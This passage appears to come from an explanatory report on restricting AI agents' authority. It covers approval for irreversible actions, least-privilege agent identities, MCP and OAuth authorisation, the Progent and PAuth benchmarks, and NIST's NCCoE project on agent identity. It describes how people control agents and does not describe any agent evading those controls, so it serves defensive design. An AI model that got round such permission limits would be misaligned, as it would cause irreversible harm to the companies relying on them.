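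Shajari argues that the aim should be useful autonomy, because agents could take over whole professional services, which would bring greater value but also greater consequences if they were given the wrong authority. He would let an agent's authority grow as evidence of its reliability accumulates and shrink when conditions change.

The experiments suggest that limits interfere little with an agent's work when a request is specific. Progent left task completion roughly unchanged, and PAuth approved every fully specified request without asking. Limits interfere more when a request is vague, as in the 29 tasks that PAuth referred to the user. These benchmarks consist mostly of short tasks, so they probably understate how much limits would hinder long, open-ended work, where it is hardest to predict which permissions an agent will need.

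Whether an action can be undone is a more practical basis for limiting an agent than the risk of its task. Even sorting supplier emails is risky if the agent can also read every invoice and write to anyone. A company could let an agent draft messages, edit a separate copy of the code or work on a copy of a database without approval, since it can discard the results. It could require approval for payments, for deleting the only copy of something and for sending data outside the company, because these can't be undone. At the retailer, Dana's agent would keep most of its value, and she would need to check only the messages that leave the company.

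### Products and standards

Cloud providers now advise customers to treat agents as separate principals. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (July 2026) recommends giving each agent a managed identity with permissions tied to its role. Microsoft warns that a misconfigured permission may do more damage with an agent than with a traditional service account, because an agent can work across several systems in a single task. A managed identity replaces the borrowed login, but the agent keeps its role's permissions between tasks, so the company needs another mechanism to limit the agent to one task.

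The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools, bases authorisation on a draft of OAuth 2.1, the next version of OAuth. MCP advises clients to start with minimal permissions and request more when they need them. An OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application request permission for specific details, such as an amount and a recipient. Sharma and colleagues object that every value must be known when the user approves the request, so a task with several steps again needs one approval per step.

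In the United States, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), part of NIST, is considering how to fit these standards together. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, set out the idea in February and invited comments until 2 April. Besides MCP and OAuth, they list OpenID Connect and three other candidates:

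- SPIFFE, a framework for giving each running program a cryptographic identity
- SCIM, which automates the creation and removal of accounts across systems
- Next Generation Access Control, which combines users, resources and policies in one graph.

Their open questions include how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions, how an agent should prove its authority for a particular step, and how to link its actions to the person who approved them. They also ask whether a user with access to each of several sources should be allowed to see an answer that an agent has assembled from them.

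The NCCoE plans to produce a practical guide based on systems built in its laboratories with commercial products, but the project had not reached that stage by mid-November 2026. According to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (for "super intelligence") in place of "AI", the centre had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It was releasing material and taking feedback on a rolling basis.

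The project will begin with agents that companies run on their own systems. It leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would not yet cover how the retailer should handle a supplier's agent that requests access to its orders.
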